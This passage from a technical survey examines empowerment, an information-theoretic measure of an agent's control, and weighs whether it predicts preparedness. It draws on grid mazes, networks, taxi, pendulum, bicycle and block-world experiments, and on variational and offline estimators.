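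Salge and colleagues chose the power limit because it makes the problem solvable, but they think fixed upper and lower bounds on each motor would often be more realistic. When they wrote their survey, they knew of no direct method for calculating empowerment with such bounds for systems with several inputs and outputs and correlated noise across sensors.

### Do the settings describe the agent's real body?

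A defender of empowerment can reply that most of these settings are facts about the agent. Klyubin and colleagues designed the measure to reflect an agent's sensors and actuators. A robot with a camera can perceive more of its influence than the same robot without one, so the two robots' empowerment should differ. It is also useful to know when a stronger motor changes which posture gives a robot the most options.

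This reply is convincing when someone has measured the settings. An engineer can test how precisely a robot's sensor records its position, how much its readings vary and how hard its motors can push. The modeller can also include limits on energy. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* defines "feasible empowerment", which counts only the action sequences that an agent can complete within its initial budget. For example, a robot on an open grid with enough charge for only three moves can reach 25 cells in five steps, rather than the 61 it could reach without that limit. Its empowerment is then 4.64 bits instead of 5.93.

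The reply is weaker when the modeller picks a setting because it gives an interesting result. Salge and colleagues say that how to choose suitable levels of power and resolution is still a research question. If a designer blurs a robot's sensor in the model until the ranking stops being flat, the model no longer describes the robot's real sensor. If the designer includes only some of the sensors, such as the location sensor to keep an agent moving, the model doesn't describe the whole body.

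The horizon is the hardest setting to justify in this way. A system in which the effects of inputs soon fade may have a natural timescale, but a robot that can move a box permanently has none. We could set the horizon to the time until the robot will next need its options, but this requires some knowledge of the tasks ahead, and empowerment was supposed to be measurable without it.

Empowerment also may not measure preparedness even if the agent's body is described accurately. A sensor that shows the person in the hall all seven switches is realistic, but with it, empowerment is still higher for the useless switchboard than for the open doors.

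Some comparisons hold whatever the settings. Suppose an agent in a deterministic world can reach every outcome from a hall that it can reach from a cupboard, and more, within a given horizon. Whatever its sensor, the agent never has more empowerment in the cupboard than in the hall, because the hall's outcomes include all of the cupboard's and so produce at least as many distinct readings. In the linear model, an arm with squared gains of 4 and 1 has more empowerment than one with squared gains of 2 and 1 at every level of power and noise.

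When neither state has this kind of advantage, a modeller can repeat the calculation across a range of plausible settings and report where the order changes. For the sealed room and the corridor, knowing that the order changes after four steps is more useful than having a single ranking.

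## Potential influence and influence the agent can use

A robot stands at a locked door with a keypad. One four-digit code opens the door, the other 9,999 leave it shut, and the robot's sensor registers only whether the door is open. Even though the robot doesn't know the code, it has 1 bit of empowerment over the next four key presses, because they can lead to either of two sensor readings.

This robot's first attempt to open the door has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, while a robot that knows the code will succeed every time. The two robots have the same empowerment because they have the same body and face the same door, but only the second is ready to open it.

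This is a fault only if empowerment is meant to describe the robot's own readiness. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of a body and its surroundings, and notes that a particular way of behaving may attain less. Such a measure is useful to an engineer who wants to know what a body makes possible, but it is a poor guide for an agent choosing where to wait for its next task, because a keypad the agent can't operate scores as well as one it can.

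Some obstacles do lower the robot's empowerment. If its finger slips, the channel becomes noisier, and the "feasible empowerment" in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* excludes action sequences that the robot lacks the energy to complete. But not knowing the code lowers empowerment only if the modeller calculates the channel from what the robot knows.

### What the agent knows about the state

Salge and colleagues express the rule that knowledge of the state never lowers average empowerment as an inequality:

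context-free ≤ contextual ≤ state-dependent

State-dependent empowerment, averaged over states, applies to an agent that always knows which state it is in. Context-free empowerment applies to an agent that knows nothing about its current state, so its table of probabilities is averaged over all states. Contextual empowerment applies to an agent that can recognise some feature of its state, such as being in the north of a maze, so the probabilities are averaged only over the states that share that feature.

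Suppose a lever sends a wagon left or right, and half the time someone has reversed the mechanism. As with the reversed steering, an operator who can't tell which condition holds has no control over the wagon's direction. An indicator that is sometimes wrong gives the operator part of that control:

| What the operator knows | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | 0 |
| An indicator that is right 80% of the time | 0.28 |
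| An indicator that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| The actual condition of the mechanism | 1 |

The inequality holds because blending channels can lose information but never adds any, and because an operator who knows more can choose a different distribution of actions for each case.

At the keypad, state-dependent empowerment is 1 bit. Context-free empowerment is zero if every code is equally likely to be right, because the choice of code then doesn't affect the chance of success. If a note narrows the code to two possibilities, contextual empowerment is 0.32 bits.

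Salge and colleagues also define the smallest context that gives an agent its full state-dependent empowerment. The lever requires 1 bit of knowledge about its mechanism, while the keypad requires the whole code, or 13.3 bits, for the same 1 bit of control. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that an agent could build its picture of the world from such contexts, since they contain only the differences that affect what its actions do.

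Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a measure of this type in the experiment with two food sources. They calculated empowerment for each combination of the agent's position and its belief about which sources were full, so the result reflected what the agent knew.

### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, name versions of empowerment according to which probabilities go into the formula. Objective empowerment uses the actual probabilities of an action's effects, while subjective empowerment uses the probabilities the agent assigns to them. "True" empowerment would be what the agent can actually do, but Wilson and colleagues, who include Polani, say they have no operational definition of it.

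The keypad shows why true empowerment is hard to define. Suppose the robot is certain that the code is 1234, but it is 5678. Subjective empowerment is 1 bit, because the robot believes it can open the door or leave it shut. Objective empowerment is also 1 bit, yet the robot fails whenever it tries to open the door. We therefore can't find true empowerment by taking the smaller of subjective and objective empowerment.

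Wilson and colleagues also separate potential from actual empowerment, using an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal she will shoot, so her actual empowerment is low. Actual empowerment is therefore a poor measure of preparedness, because knowing what to do next doesn't make a player less ready for the game.

To study how exploration affects empowerment, they used a small T-shaped maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other gives a shock, and both arrangements are equally likely. Either side is a trap, where the agent will sense the same thing whatever it does next. The cue shows an arrow pointing to the cheese. Wilson and colleagues calculated subjective potential empowerment one step ahead:

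| Situation | Distinguishable actions | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 |
| In a trap | 1 | 0 |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.58 |

At the start, left and right count as one action because each gives an even chance of cheese or shock. Once the agent has seen the cue, it can tell them apart. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploration increases empowerment, and that an agent minimising free energy, as active inference prescribes, doesn't need empowerment as an extra objective. They add that exploration also depends on empowerment, since an agent in the trap has no influence left and can't go and look at the cue.

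However, the cue changes only what the agent knows. If we count the cheese's location as part of the state, the agent's state-dependent empowerment was already 1.58 bits at the start, because the three actions would have led to three different observations. The cue raises the agent's contextual empowerment, which closes the gap between it and state-dependent empowerment.

Some discoveries lower an agent's subjective empowerment. Suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone, and thinks there is an even chance that the button is connected to a lamp. Its subjective empowerment is then 0.32 bits. Inspecting the wiring will raise this to 1 bit if the button is connected and lower it to zero if it isn't. The average rises to 0.5 bits, as the inequality requires.

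The result also depends on the sensor. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its position as well as the cheese or shock, so the three actions are distinguishable from the start. Empowerment is then at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues suggest calculating empowerment only over observations the agent has preferences about.

### Reacting along the way

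A one-step calculation counts the benefit of the cue only after the agent has visited it. A two-step calculation could count it in advance, but only if the agent may react to what it sees. In the open-loop version, the agent commits to both actions at the start. "Cue, then left" and "cue, then right" each end in cheese half the time, so the agent's empowerment remains 1 bit. In the closed-loop version, the agent can follow a strategy such as "visit the cue, then go to the cheese". It can secure cheese, a shock or another look at the arrow, and these three outcomes give it 1.58 bits of empowerment.

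Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios but to add a lot of computation. Feedback can't help when the agent knows the state and the world is deterministic, because the agent can predict every reading. The T-maze is different because the agent can discover hidden information in time to use it.

Feedback also complicates the mathematics. A robot that copies the flickering screen may share 2 bits of mutual information with it per step, although the robot has no effect on the images. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, removes this reverse influence:

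I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

At each step i, we measure how much information the actions so far give about the new reading Sᵢ beyond what the earlier readings gave, and we add these amounts over all steps. For the robot at the screen, every term is zero. Abel and colleagues restate a conservation law for this quantity, under which the total mutual information equals the directed information from actions to readings plus the directed information from readings to actions. They credit Philippe Capdepuy with using directed information to define closed-loop empowerment in 2011.

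In 2025, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani proposed "process empowerment". *Goal Revelation* describes it as "feedback-aware" and takes a similar approach in its own measure of influence over a whole path. This measure is never lower than the original empowerment, because an agent that can react can still follow a fixed sequence of actions, and the path includes the final state.

Counting the whole path can also count reactions that never happen. Suppose a light shows whether the lever works normally or in reverse, and the operator pulls the lever without looking at the light. The wagon's direction alone reveals nothing about the pull, but the direction and the light together reveal it completely. The path therefore carries 1 bit about the pull, even though the operator would still send the wagon the wrong way half the time. To measure whether the operator can choose the direction, we should let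 the operator react to the light but count only where the wagon goes.

### The influence of a set of skills

Ji and colleagues use a closed-loop definition of this kind. Their agent has a set of skills, each a complete way of behaving that can respond to events. They measure how much can be learned about the skill the agent used from its state at a random future time that depends on a discount rate. Effective empowerment is the value of this measure for a particular set of skills, all used equally often. Potential empowerment is the highest value possible with any set. A robot that hasn't learned the code has no skill for opening the door, so its effective empowerment there is close to zero.

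Their main theorem describes potential empowerment as a radius. Each way of behaving gives a distribution over the states the agent may later be in. The center is a reference distribution chosen to be as close as possible to all of these, and the agent's potential empowerment is the distance from this reference to the farthest of them. Distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. In the room with four lamps, over a long horizon, the best reference gives each lamp a probability of one quarter. The distribution for "always the third lamp" is 2 bits from this reference, and the agent's empowerment is also 2 bits.

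The same number also measures how much an agent gains by sticking to one skill. An agent that picks a skill at random for every attempt needs four attempts on average to light a particular lamp, while an agent that commits to the right skill needs one. The difference between the logarithms of 4 and 1 is again 2 bits. Ji and colleagues prove that this holds in general for worlds with discrete states.

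These results support the older observation that states with high empowerment are central. In one simulation, an agent started in a hallway with a key at the far end and needed the key to reach parts of the grid. Following the policy of seeking potential empowerment, it fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room. In another simulation, the highest values moved to a narrow opening between two areas when the agent gave enough weight to the future.

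Another theorem connects empowerment with reward. Each state receives a random reward with a mean of zero, and the agent sees these rewards and then picks the skill with the highest average reward. Its expected reward is at least the mutual information between skills and later states, in nats, divided by about 2. For four perfectly controlled lamps, this lower bound is 0.69, and the agent's actual expected reward is about 2.06. If the agent had to choose its lamp before seeing the rewards, its expected reward would be zero.

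Because this is only a minimum, it doesn't rank states. The agent with two perfect actions has higher empowerment than the one with four actions that each work 70% of the time. But with the same random rewards on the four lamps, a single press earns the first agent 1.13 on average and the second 1.24. Ji and colleagues give a similar counterexample comparing two destinations with three.

They also prove that the guarantee fails in two other settings:

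- **Continuous states.** An agent may have any number of distinguishable skills whose results all lie within a tiny region. If the reward changes smoothly from place to place, they all earn nearly the same.
- **Uneven rewards.** If rewards vary only among outcomes that the agent can't control, its empowerment can be as large as we like while its choice of skill earns it almost nothing.

Ji and colleagues regard this as a partial answer to Salge's AI hypothesis, which they say is not true in general.

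### Estimating influence from experience

An agent that learns from experience lacks the full table of probabilities that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs. It can instead train a guesser, q, like the model in on-policy empowerment that infers each action from its result. The guesser's success gives a minimum for the mutual information, with the starting state s held fixed:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(A | s, S′)

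*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out the derivation of a "variational lower bound". The exact formula contains the true probability of the action given the states, and replacing it with an estimate can only lower the average logarithm. An agent can raise the bound by training the model that makes the estimate.

Suppose the agent presses the four lamp buttons equally often, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. If the guesser assigns 70% to the correct button each time, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.7, or 1.49 bits. A perfect guesser raises the bound to the true value of 2 bits, and one that ignores the lamps gives a bound of zero.

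Mohamed and Rezende, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), compared this approach with exact calculations in environments of up to 400 states. Their method worked from images of 20 by 20 pixels and produced maps with peaks in the same places as the exact ones, which is what matters for an agent that moves towards the peak. Its computation also did not grow exponentially with the horizon. Mohamed and Rezende judged the match by comparing heat maps, and only in environments small enough for the exact method.

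An agent that seeks empowerment has more to learn. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) lists three parts: a distribution of trial actions, the guesser, and a separate policy that takes the agent to states where estimated empowerment is high.

### Skill discovery

Skill-discovery algorithms give the agent a random label, let it act on that label for a while, and reward it if a guesser can infer the label from the states the agent reached. Over time, each label comes to stand for a recognisable way of behaving, or skill. These algorithms raise effective empowerment, and their designers hope the skills will be useful when the agent is later given a task.

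Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms that maximise mutual information don't learn a set of skills containing the best behaviour for every reward.

The choice of actions that maximizes mutual information can leave out a useful action. For example, one lever lights a red lamp 95% of the time and otherwise rings a bell. A second does the same with a blue lamp. A third lights the red lamp 40% of the time, lights the blue lamp 40% of the time and rings the bell 20% of the time. The highest mutual information between lever and result is 0.95 bits, and the agent gets it by using only the first two levers, because the third lever's results are easy to confuse with theirs. But if someone later wants the bell, the third lever is four times as likely to ring it as either of the others.

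Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average behaviour across the learned skills is the best starting point for an agent that will then adapt to a reward chosen by an adversary. It is best in the sense that it minimises regret, the shortfall from what the agent could have achieved. The proof assumes a particular way of adapting. The missing lever remains a problem for an agent that can't adapt further and must pick one of its existing skills.

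### Learning from recorded data

All these estimators require the agent to try things out, which is slow and sometimes dangerous for a real robot. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate potential empowerment from recordings of some other policy's behaviour. The difficulty is that the recordings don't say what the policy was trying to do, so there is no label to guess. Their method works around this as follows:

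1. Create 50 skills, which begin without any meaning.
2. From recorded transitions, learn to predict where each skill would eventually take the agent. The prediction for one state builds on the prediction for the next, so nobody has to run the skill.
3. Adjust the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart, with a small penalty for straying from the recorded actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 together, here for a million training steps, then calculate the mutual information between skills and predicted futures.

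With 50 equally likely skills, the result can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. Garg and colleagues also add slight noise to the actions because, without it, continuous positions give a nearly flat ranking.

Tests of the method used OGBench, a set of simulated control tasks with recorded data. When a four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball, the estimate peaked next to the ball and fell sharply after the robot kicked it away. In a maze, it peaked at two junctions and fell in dead ends. In another maze, it dropped sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. When an arm picked up a cube, the estimate fell while the cube was in the air, because the gripper had to stay closed.

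For comparison, they adapted four existing estimators to recorded data. DADS measures the influence of skills, and the others measure the influence of single actions:

| Adapted estimator | Resulting map |
|---|---|
| DADS | At its maximum almost everywhere |
| CF | Noisy, with only the coarser trends |
| CF-FlowBC | No comparable map |
| DV | Virtually unbounded values |

Garg and colleagues judged the maps by whether they looked right, because the true values are intractable in these environments. They also tested whether the estimate could guide a new agent that was rewarded only for reaching a goal. Rewarding empowerment directly might keep the agent in one high-empowerment spot, so they added a bonus based on the highest empowerment reached along its path. They reduced the bonus's weight to zero by halfway through training.

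They had trained estimators on nine datasets from four environments. Adding the bonus to a standard goal-reaching algorithm improved learning on five of the datasets, over five random seeds per setting. The five were the two for moving a cube, two of the three for the four-legged robot's maze, and one for the maze with teleporters. On the other four, the agent did about as well as it did without the bonus. These included the ball task, even though its map had looked convincing. The bonus also sped up learning for some agents that already had a reward for novelty or a set of skills learned from the data.

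### What a lower bound says about preparedness

A variational estimate can fall below the true empowerment because the guesser is poor, the agent uses its actions in the wrong proportions, or the agent hasn't discovered some of its skills. If the models behind the estimate are accurate, a high value means the agent has behaviours that produce at least that much distinguishable variety and can repeat them. With recorded data, errors in the learned predictions can push the estimate above the true value.

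We can infer much less from a low estimate than from a high one. Two states with estimates of 2 and 3 bits could have true empowerment of 5 and 3 bits, so an agent that follows the estimates may leave the better state. Matching peaks in small mazes are some reassurance, but they don't rule out this error elsewhere.

An estimate that falls short of an agent's empowerment is sometimes a better measure of its preparedness. A robot that tries random codes at the keypad will almost never see the door open, and the mutual information between its codes and the door is about 0.0015 bits. This badly underestimates the robot's empowerment, because the capacity is 1 bit, but it describes far more accurately what the robot can do if someone asks it to open the door. However, a robot with full control of its four lamps could get the same low score as an untrained guesser. To tell the two apart, someone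 has to ask each robot for a particular result and count how often it succeeds.

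## Evidence that influence predicts success

A goalkeeper facing a penalty usually stands in the middle of the goal because he doesn't know where the ball will go. Jung and colleagues use this example to explain why an agent with no current task should wait in a state of high empowerment, from which it can quickly reach many other states. The example also suggests a testable prediction that, if kickers spread their shots evenly, a goalkeeper who starts in the middle should save more of them than one who starts beside a post.

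To test whether empowerment predicts success, a researcher would measure the empowerment of several states, pick goals that played no part in the measurement, and count how often an agent succeeds from each state. Seeing an agent that seeks empowerment do something sensible, such as balancing a pole, is weaker evidence, because the people who call the behaviour sensible generally had a goal in mind when they chose the experiment, rather than picking one afterwards. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues still listed it as an open question when maximising empowerment would help with a task that someone specifies later.

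### Central cells in the maze

Klyubin and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in their 10-by-10 maze. For each cell, they calculated the agent's ten-step empowerment and the average length of the shortest paths to all the other cells. The average distance measures how ready the agent is for one type of demand, reaching a cell that is later chosen at random. An agent that starts from a cell with a lower average distance will, on average, get there sooner.

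The averages ranged from roughly 6 to 16 moves, and cells with lower averages tended to have higher empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues call the two measures "roughly anti-correlated" and show a scatter plot, but they give no correlation coefficient, so we can't tell how often choosing the cell with higher empowerment would mean choosing the worse of two cells.

Some of this agreement is a matter of arithmetic. In a deterministic maze, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of N(n), the number of cells within n moves. The average distance depends on the same counts:

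average distance = (1/99) × Σ [100 − N(n)], where the sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on

A cell seven moves away is out of reach at horizons 0 to 6, so it adds 1 to each of seven terms, for a total equal to its distance. Ten-step empowerment gives N(10), the number of cells within reach in ten moves, and this number is a minimum for the counts at all longer horizons, so we should expect empowerment and distance to be related.

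Empowerment and average distance can still disagree. Suppose an agent can reach 50 of the 100 cells within ten moves from either of two starting points. The remaining 50 cells are 11 moves away from the first point and 30 moves away from the second. Ten-step empowerment is 5.64 bits at both points, but the average distances differ by about 9.6 moves if the nearer cells are equally close in both cases. The plot suggests that such differences were not large enough in this maze to hide the general pattern.

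Klyubin and colleagues argue that empowerment and average distance would no longer match if a predator entered the maze. Average distance wouldn't help the agent avoid the predator. Empowerment would fall near the predator, provided the modeller assumes that every action has the same effect once the agent is dead. They don't simulate this case.

### Centrality in larger worlds

In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents*, repeated the comparison with a standard measure from network analysis. The closeness centrality of a node v is the reciprocal of its average distance from all the others:

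C(v) = (g − 1) / Σ d(v, u), where the sum is over the other nodes u

Here g is the number of nodes, and d(v, u) is the smallest number of steps from v to u. Calculating this measure requires a map of the whole network, while n-step empowerment requires only the part within n steps of v. A strong correlation between the two would mean that an agent can learn something about its position in the whole network from its immediate surroundings.

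Anthony and colleagues built their first network from the grid with a pushable box. Each node was an arrangement of the agent and box, and each link was an action. They started the agent on top of the box and followed every sequence of 30 actions, which produced 419,121 arrangements. For the arrangements in which the box was still in its original place, they compared centrality with the agent's empowerment over three, five and seven steps.

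They report a very strong correlation, again in plots without coefficients, but it did not hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. Empowerment was then the same everywhere (4.64 bits with a three-step horizon, 5.93 with five steps and 6.82 with seven), while centrality still varied. An agent that moved to increase its empowerment would have no reason to approach the box from far away. A longer horizon enlarged the area in which empowerment was informative.

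The way Anthony and colleagues built the network may also have strengthened the correlation. The network contains only what the agent can reach within 30 moves of its starting point, so arrangements near the starting point have short average distances partly because of this cutoff. The same thing happens on an infinite empty grid with no box. If we keep only the 61 cells within five moves of a chosen cell, the chosen cell is on average 3.67 moves from the others, and a cell at one of the region's four corners is on average 6.92 moves from the others. On the infinite grid, the two cells are equally well placed and have the same empowerment. Anthony and colleagues checked that networks of 20, 25 and 30 moves gave closely related centralities, but all three networks have the same centre, so this check doesn't rule out the effect.

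Their second network avoids this problem. It was "scale-free", meaning that a few nodes have very many links and most have few, as with pages on the web. They began with three connected nodes and added others one at a time until there were 400,000. Each new node was linked to three existing ones, and nodes that already had many links were more likely to be chosen.

Even two-step empowerment correlated strongly with centrality among the most central nodes, and three-step empowerment correlated more strongly. At longer horizons the agent could reach almost the whole network from anywhere, so its empowerment approached the maximum of log₂ 400,000, or 18.6 bits, at most nodes. The correlation then weakened among the central nodes.

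A horizon can therefore be too short or too long to predict centrality. Anthony and colleagues suggest that an agent in an unknown world should start with the shortest horizon and lengthen it until its options begin to differ. This ranks the options, but the ranking may not be useful. In the comparison between a sealed room and a long corridor, the two already differ at one step, so the agent would choose the room and never discover that the corridor offers more from five steps onwards.

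Because both networks are deterministic, Anthony and colleagues calculated empowerment by counting nearby nodes. They describe the comparison as a "sanity check" and expect that a local version of centrality would have correlated about as well. The comparison supports the idea that counting nearby states can indicate an agent's position in the whole network, but it can't show that channel capacity is a better predictor than a simple count. It also doesn't measure the agent's success at any task. Average distance is a proxy for success only if every state is equally likely to become the goal.

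### Sensors that evolve for influence

In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin and colleagues asked what sensors an agent would have if evolution selected for empowerment. Their agent was on an infinite grid with a source at its centre, whose signal weakened with the square of the distance. The agent could stay still or move one cell, and its sensor reported which of several points around it had the strongest signal.

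An evolutionary algorithm varied the positions of these points, up to a maximum of 20, and kept the layouts that gave the highest four-step empowerment after a small charge for each point. Klyubin and colleagues ran it at least ten times for each starting position, with 1,000 generations in each run. The best layouts gave these results:

| Cells from the source (horizontal, vertical) | Empowerment (bits) | Effective number of readings |
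|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4.32 | 20 |
| 10, 0 | 4.32 | 20 |
| 10, 10 | 3.91 | 15 |
| 20, 0 | 3.25 | 9.5 |
| 20, 10 | 2.86 | 7.25 |
| 20, 20 | 2.81 | 7 |

The value of 4.32 bits is the most that 20 points allow. Four moves can take the agent to 41 cells, so the number of points, rather than the agent's movement, limited this value at the source. Farther away, four moves hardly change the direction of the source, so the agent has less to detect.

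The type of sensor changed too. Near the source, the best layouts registered roughly where the agent was relative to it, while those for more distant positions registered the source's direction. Nobody had programmed either kind of information into the algorithm. This is an interesting result about design, but it doesn't test whether empowerment predicts success. The algorithm selected sensors by their empowerment, so high values show that the search worked.

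One could test whether the sensors were useful by having the agents return to the source or circle it at a fixed distance. A sensor that registers only direction should help with returning but not with keeping the distance. Salge and colleagues propose evolving organisms for some other objective and then measuring their empowerment, which would also avoid the circularity.

Klyubin and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, fixing a sensor with 16 readings and evolving the agent's moves. The agent could have up to ten different moves, each covering at most four cells in either direction. The best sets of moves gave 4 bits at the three positions nearest the source and 2.81 bits at the other three. With longer jumps allowed, four moves were enough for 4 bits at all six positions.

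Repeated runs produced many different sets of moves with exactly the same empowerment. They are equally good by this measure, but one set might return the agent to the source in one jump and another in three. Testing the agent on goals assigned later could show whether such differences matter.

### A taxi and its passenger

Jung and colleagues applied empowerment to a standard reinforcement learning problem. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid with four marked places. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to another. The taxi can move in four directions, and it can try to pick up or drop off the passenger. Each move has a 20% chance of being random. The positions of the taxi and passenger, combined with the destination, make 500 states.

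The taxi's three-step empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits in the plotted cases. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose where a passenger was waiting and up to two steps away. Once the passenger was in the taxi, it rose around the destination instead. A driver has to visit both places to complete the job, although the calculation included no fare or destination bonus.

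The taxi result is closer to a prediction than the sensor experiment, because the delivery task existed independently of empowerment. But it has a simple explanation. A taxi can pick up a passenger only where one is waiting, so being there adds a possible outcome. Completing a delivery adds more, because the program then returns the taxi to the centre and creates a new passenger. A square where the driver could switch on a radio that the sensor registered would gain empowerment in the same way, even though the radio has nothing to do with deliveries.

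### Pendulum, bicycle and acrobot

The best-known demonstrations involve balance. Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum had to swing back and forth to gain energy. The agent followed the greedy rule with a horizon of three actions, so it compared 125 sequences at each state. It swung the pendulum up without wasted movement and kept it upright for the rest of the 20-second run.

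For comparison, Jung and colleagues used dynamic programming on the same task. This method works backwards from a stated objective to find the best action in every state. The objective was to reach the upright position as fast as possible and stay there. They found that the two agents behaved in nearly the same way, which they consider remarkable because only the dynamic programming agent had information about the goal. Their evidence is a pair of plots of the pendulum's motion, and they don't report how much longer the empowerment agent took.

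The bicycle was harder to control. The simulated rider could lean or turn the handlebars either way, or do nothing, and the bicycle counted as fallen once it tilted more than 12 degrees. Jung and colleagues started it at 11 tilt angles, up to 10 degrees on each side, combined with 13 tilt speeds. The empowerment agent kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts. In many of the other cases, no rider could have kept it from falling.

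One failure came instead from errors in estimating empowerment. An upright bicycle tilting at 20 degrees per second stayed up when it tilted in one direction but fell when it tilted in the other, although the two cases are mirror images. The bicycle no longer fell when Jung and colleagues used more random samples. If a bicycle can barely be saved, a slightly wrong ranking can make it fall.

The third system, the acrobot, resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can bend only at the hips. The agent had to swing up from hanging and hold a handstand. With a horizon of five actions it did both, and its empowerment was highest in the handstand. But its two basic actions, full force in either direction, were too coarse for balancing, so Jung and colleagues added a third action that applied a ready-made balancing controller. That controller works only very close to the handstand, so the agent still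 had to work out how to swing up by itself.

These results show that a single rule can produce skilful behaviour in three different systems. They are weaker evidence about preparedness, because the researchers knew what the agent was supposed to do when they set up the calculation. For each system, they looked informally for the shortest horizon that gave the desired effect. They also set the amount of noise by trial and error, and say they have no systematic way to choose it. A stricter test would tune the settings on the pendulum and then apply the same procedure to the bicycle, without adjusting it according to whether the bicycle stayed up.

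The choice of tasks also matters, because success in all three means keeping the system away from states in which control is lost or limited. Jung and colleagues believe empowerment is particularly suited to such problems. A fallen bicycle, for example, has zero empowerment because nothing the rider does has any effect. The same agent would fail if an engineer wanted the pendulum to hang still for repairs. Even the swing-up depends on the motor, since Salge and colleagues' pendulum stayed at the bottom when they made the motor stronger.

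### Agents that rebuild their world

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let an agent alter a world of blocks inspired by the computer game Minecraft. On each turn the agent chose among 12 actions, such as moving, picking up an adjacent block or placing one it was carrying. It followed the greedy rule with a 15-step horizon, and only its own location counted as an outcome.

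Twelve actions allow about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, so the program tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the locations they reached. If one random sequence in 1,000 leads to a location, the sample has a 63% chance of including it, but the chance falls to about 10% if only one in 10,000 does. The estimate therefore favours places that the agent can reach in many ways. Salge and colleagues regard this bias as a useful accident, because such places are harder to lose access to. The bias also brings the estimate closer to what the agent could do without careful planning.

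In the first experiment, they gave the same drive to three kinds of body and let each act for 1,000 turns:

- **Climbing.** This agent could step up one block. It usually dug down first, and then built staircases from the blocks it had removed.
- **Non-climbing.** Any block in its way stopped this agent, so a hole would have trapped it. It usually stayed where it was.
- **Flying.** Gravity had no effect on this agent. It cleared away the blocks in the middle of the world because they only got in its way.

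Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each body would have had in the others' worlds. The climbing and flying agents each made a world that suited their own kind of body better than the other's. The non-climbing agent left its world almost unchanged, and that world gave both of the other bodies more empowerment than it gave the non-climbing agent. This comparison shows that the changes suited the agent's abilities, but it measures only empowerment, so it doesn't show that a climber would have done any particular job better after building its stairs.

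The second experiment put a stream of lava between the agent and most of the world. Contact with lava killed the agent, leaving it unable to move. The agent usually picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and walked across, though nobody had given it the goal of crossing. It compared only the states one action ahead, but each stage of building the bridge increased the number of places it could reach.

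In the third experiment, lava gradually spread across the ground, and no agent died in about 50 trials. With a 6% risk of death per trial, the chance of seeing no deaths in 50 trials would be only about 5%, so the true risk was probably lower. But Salge and colleagues didn't test a random agent, or one that followed another drive, in the same world, so we don't know how hard it was to survive.

The result also depends on how Salge and colleagues modelled death and on the agent having an exact model of how the lava would spread. A dead agent can't move, so it has no empowerment. They accept that an agent trained with a penalty for touching lava would also have avoided it. They think the advantage of empowerment is that the same drive led to bridges and tunnels, without a designer having to invent separate rewards for them.

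The surviving agents were not equally prepared for what might come next. Most often, the agent put a block above the lava and stood on it. Sometimes this island was only one block, and the agent did nothing more. Other agents dug a sealed cave and then enlarged it, which gave them more places to go. A few combined dams and trenches to keep part of the surface clear. Survival alone doesn't distinguish these outcomes. Salge and colleagues could have then had each agent try to reach randomly chosen locations, and checked whether the agents with higher empowerment estimates reached more of them.

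### People at the controls

Salge and colleagues also cite a study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better in situations where their empowerment was high.

It is harder to say what caused the better performance. A less reliable control lowers a person's empowerment and also makes most tasks more difficult. For example, a driver with a loose steering wheel will be frustrated and drive worse, but a measure based on her chance of reaching her destination would predict that too. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could add a control that changes something visible but irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the dashboard lights. This would increase the driver's empowerment, but there is no reason to think she would drive better.

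According to Salge and colleagues' summary of the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, people learn to avoid situations in which their actions seem to have no effect or only random ones, and being stuck in such a situation can damage their mental health. If so, people value influence, which fits the hypothesis that they behave as if they were maximising empowerment. But it doesn't follow that people with more influence reach more of their goals.

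### Measuring first and choosing the goals afterwards

Garg and colleagues came closer to testing empowerment with later goals by using it as a temporary bonus, which improved learning on five of nine datasets. A direct test of preparedness would compare starting states by varying only where the agent is when it learns its goal.

Such an experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose a large number of states in several worlds, including some with unreliable actions and some with controllable details that are unlikely to matter.
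2. Fix the horizon, sensor and noise. Record the empowerment of each state, along with the rival predictors.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen these values draw the goals at random from a stated distribution.
4. Place the same agent in each state, tell it the goal, and count how often it succeeds before a deadline.
5. Compare how well each predictor ranks the states by their success rates, and repeat with other distributions of goals.

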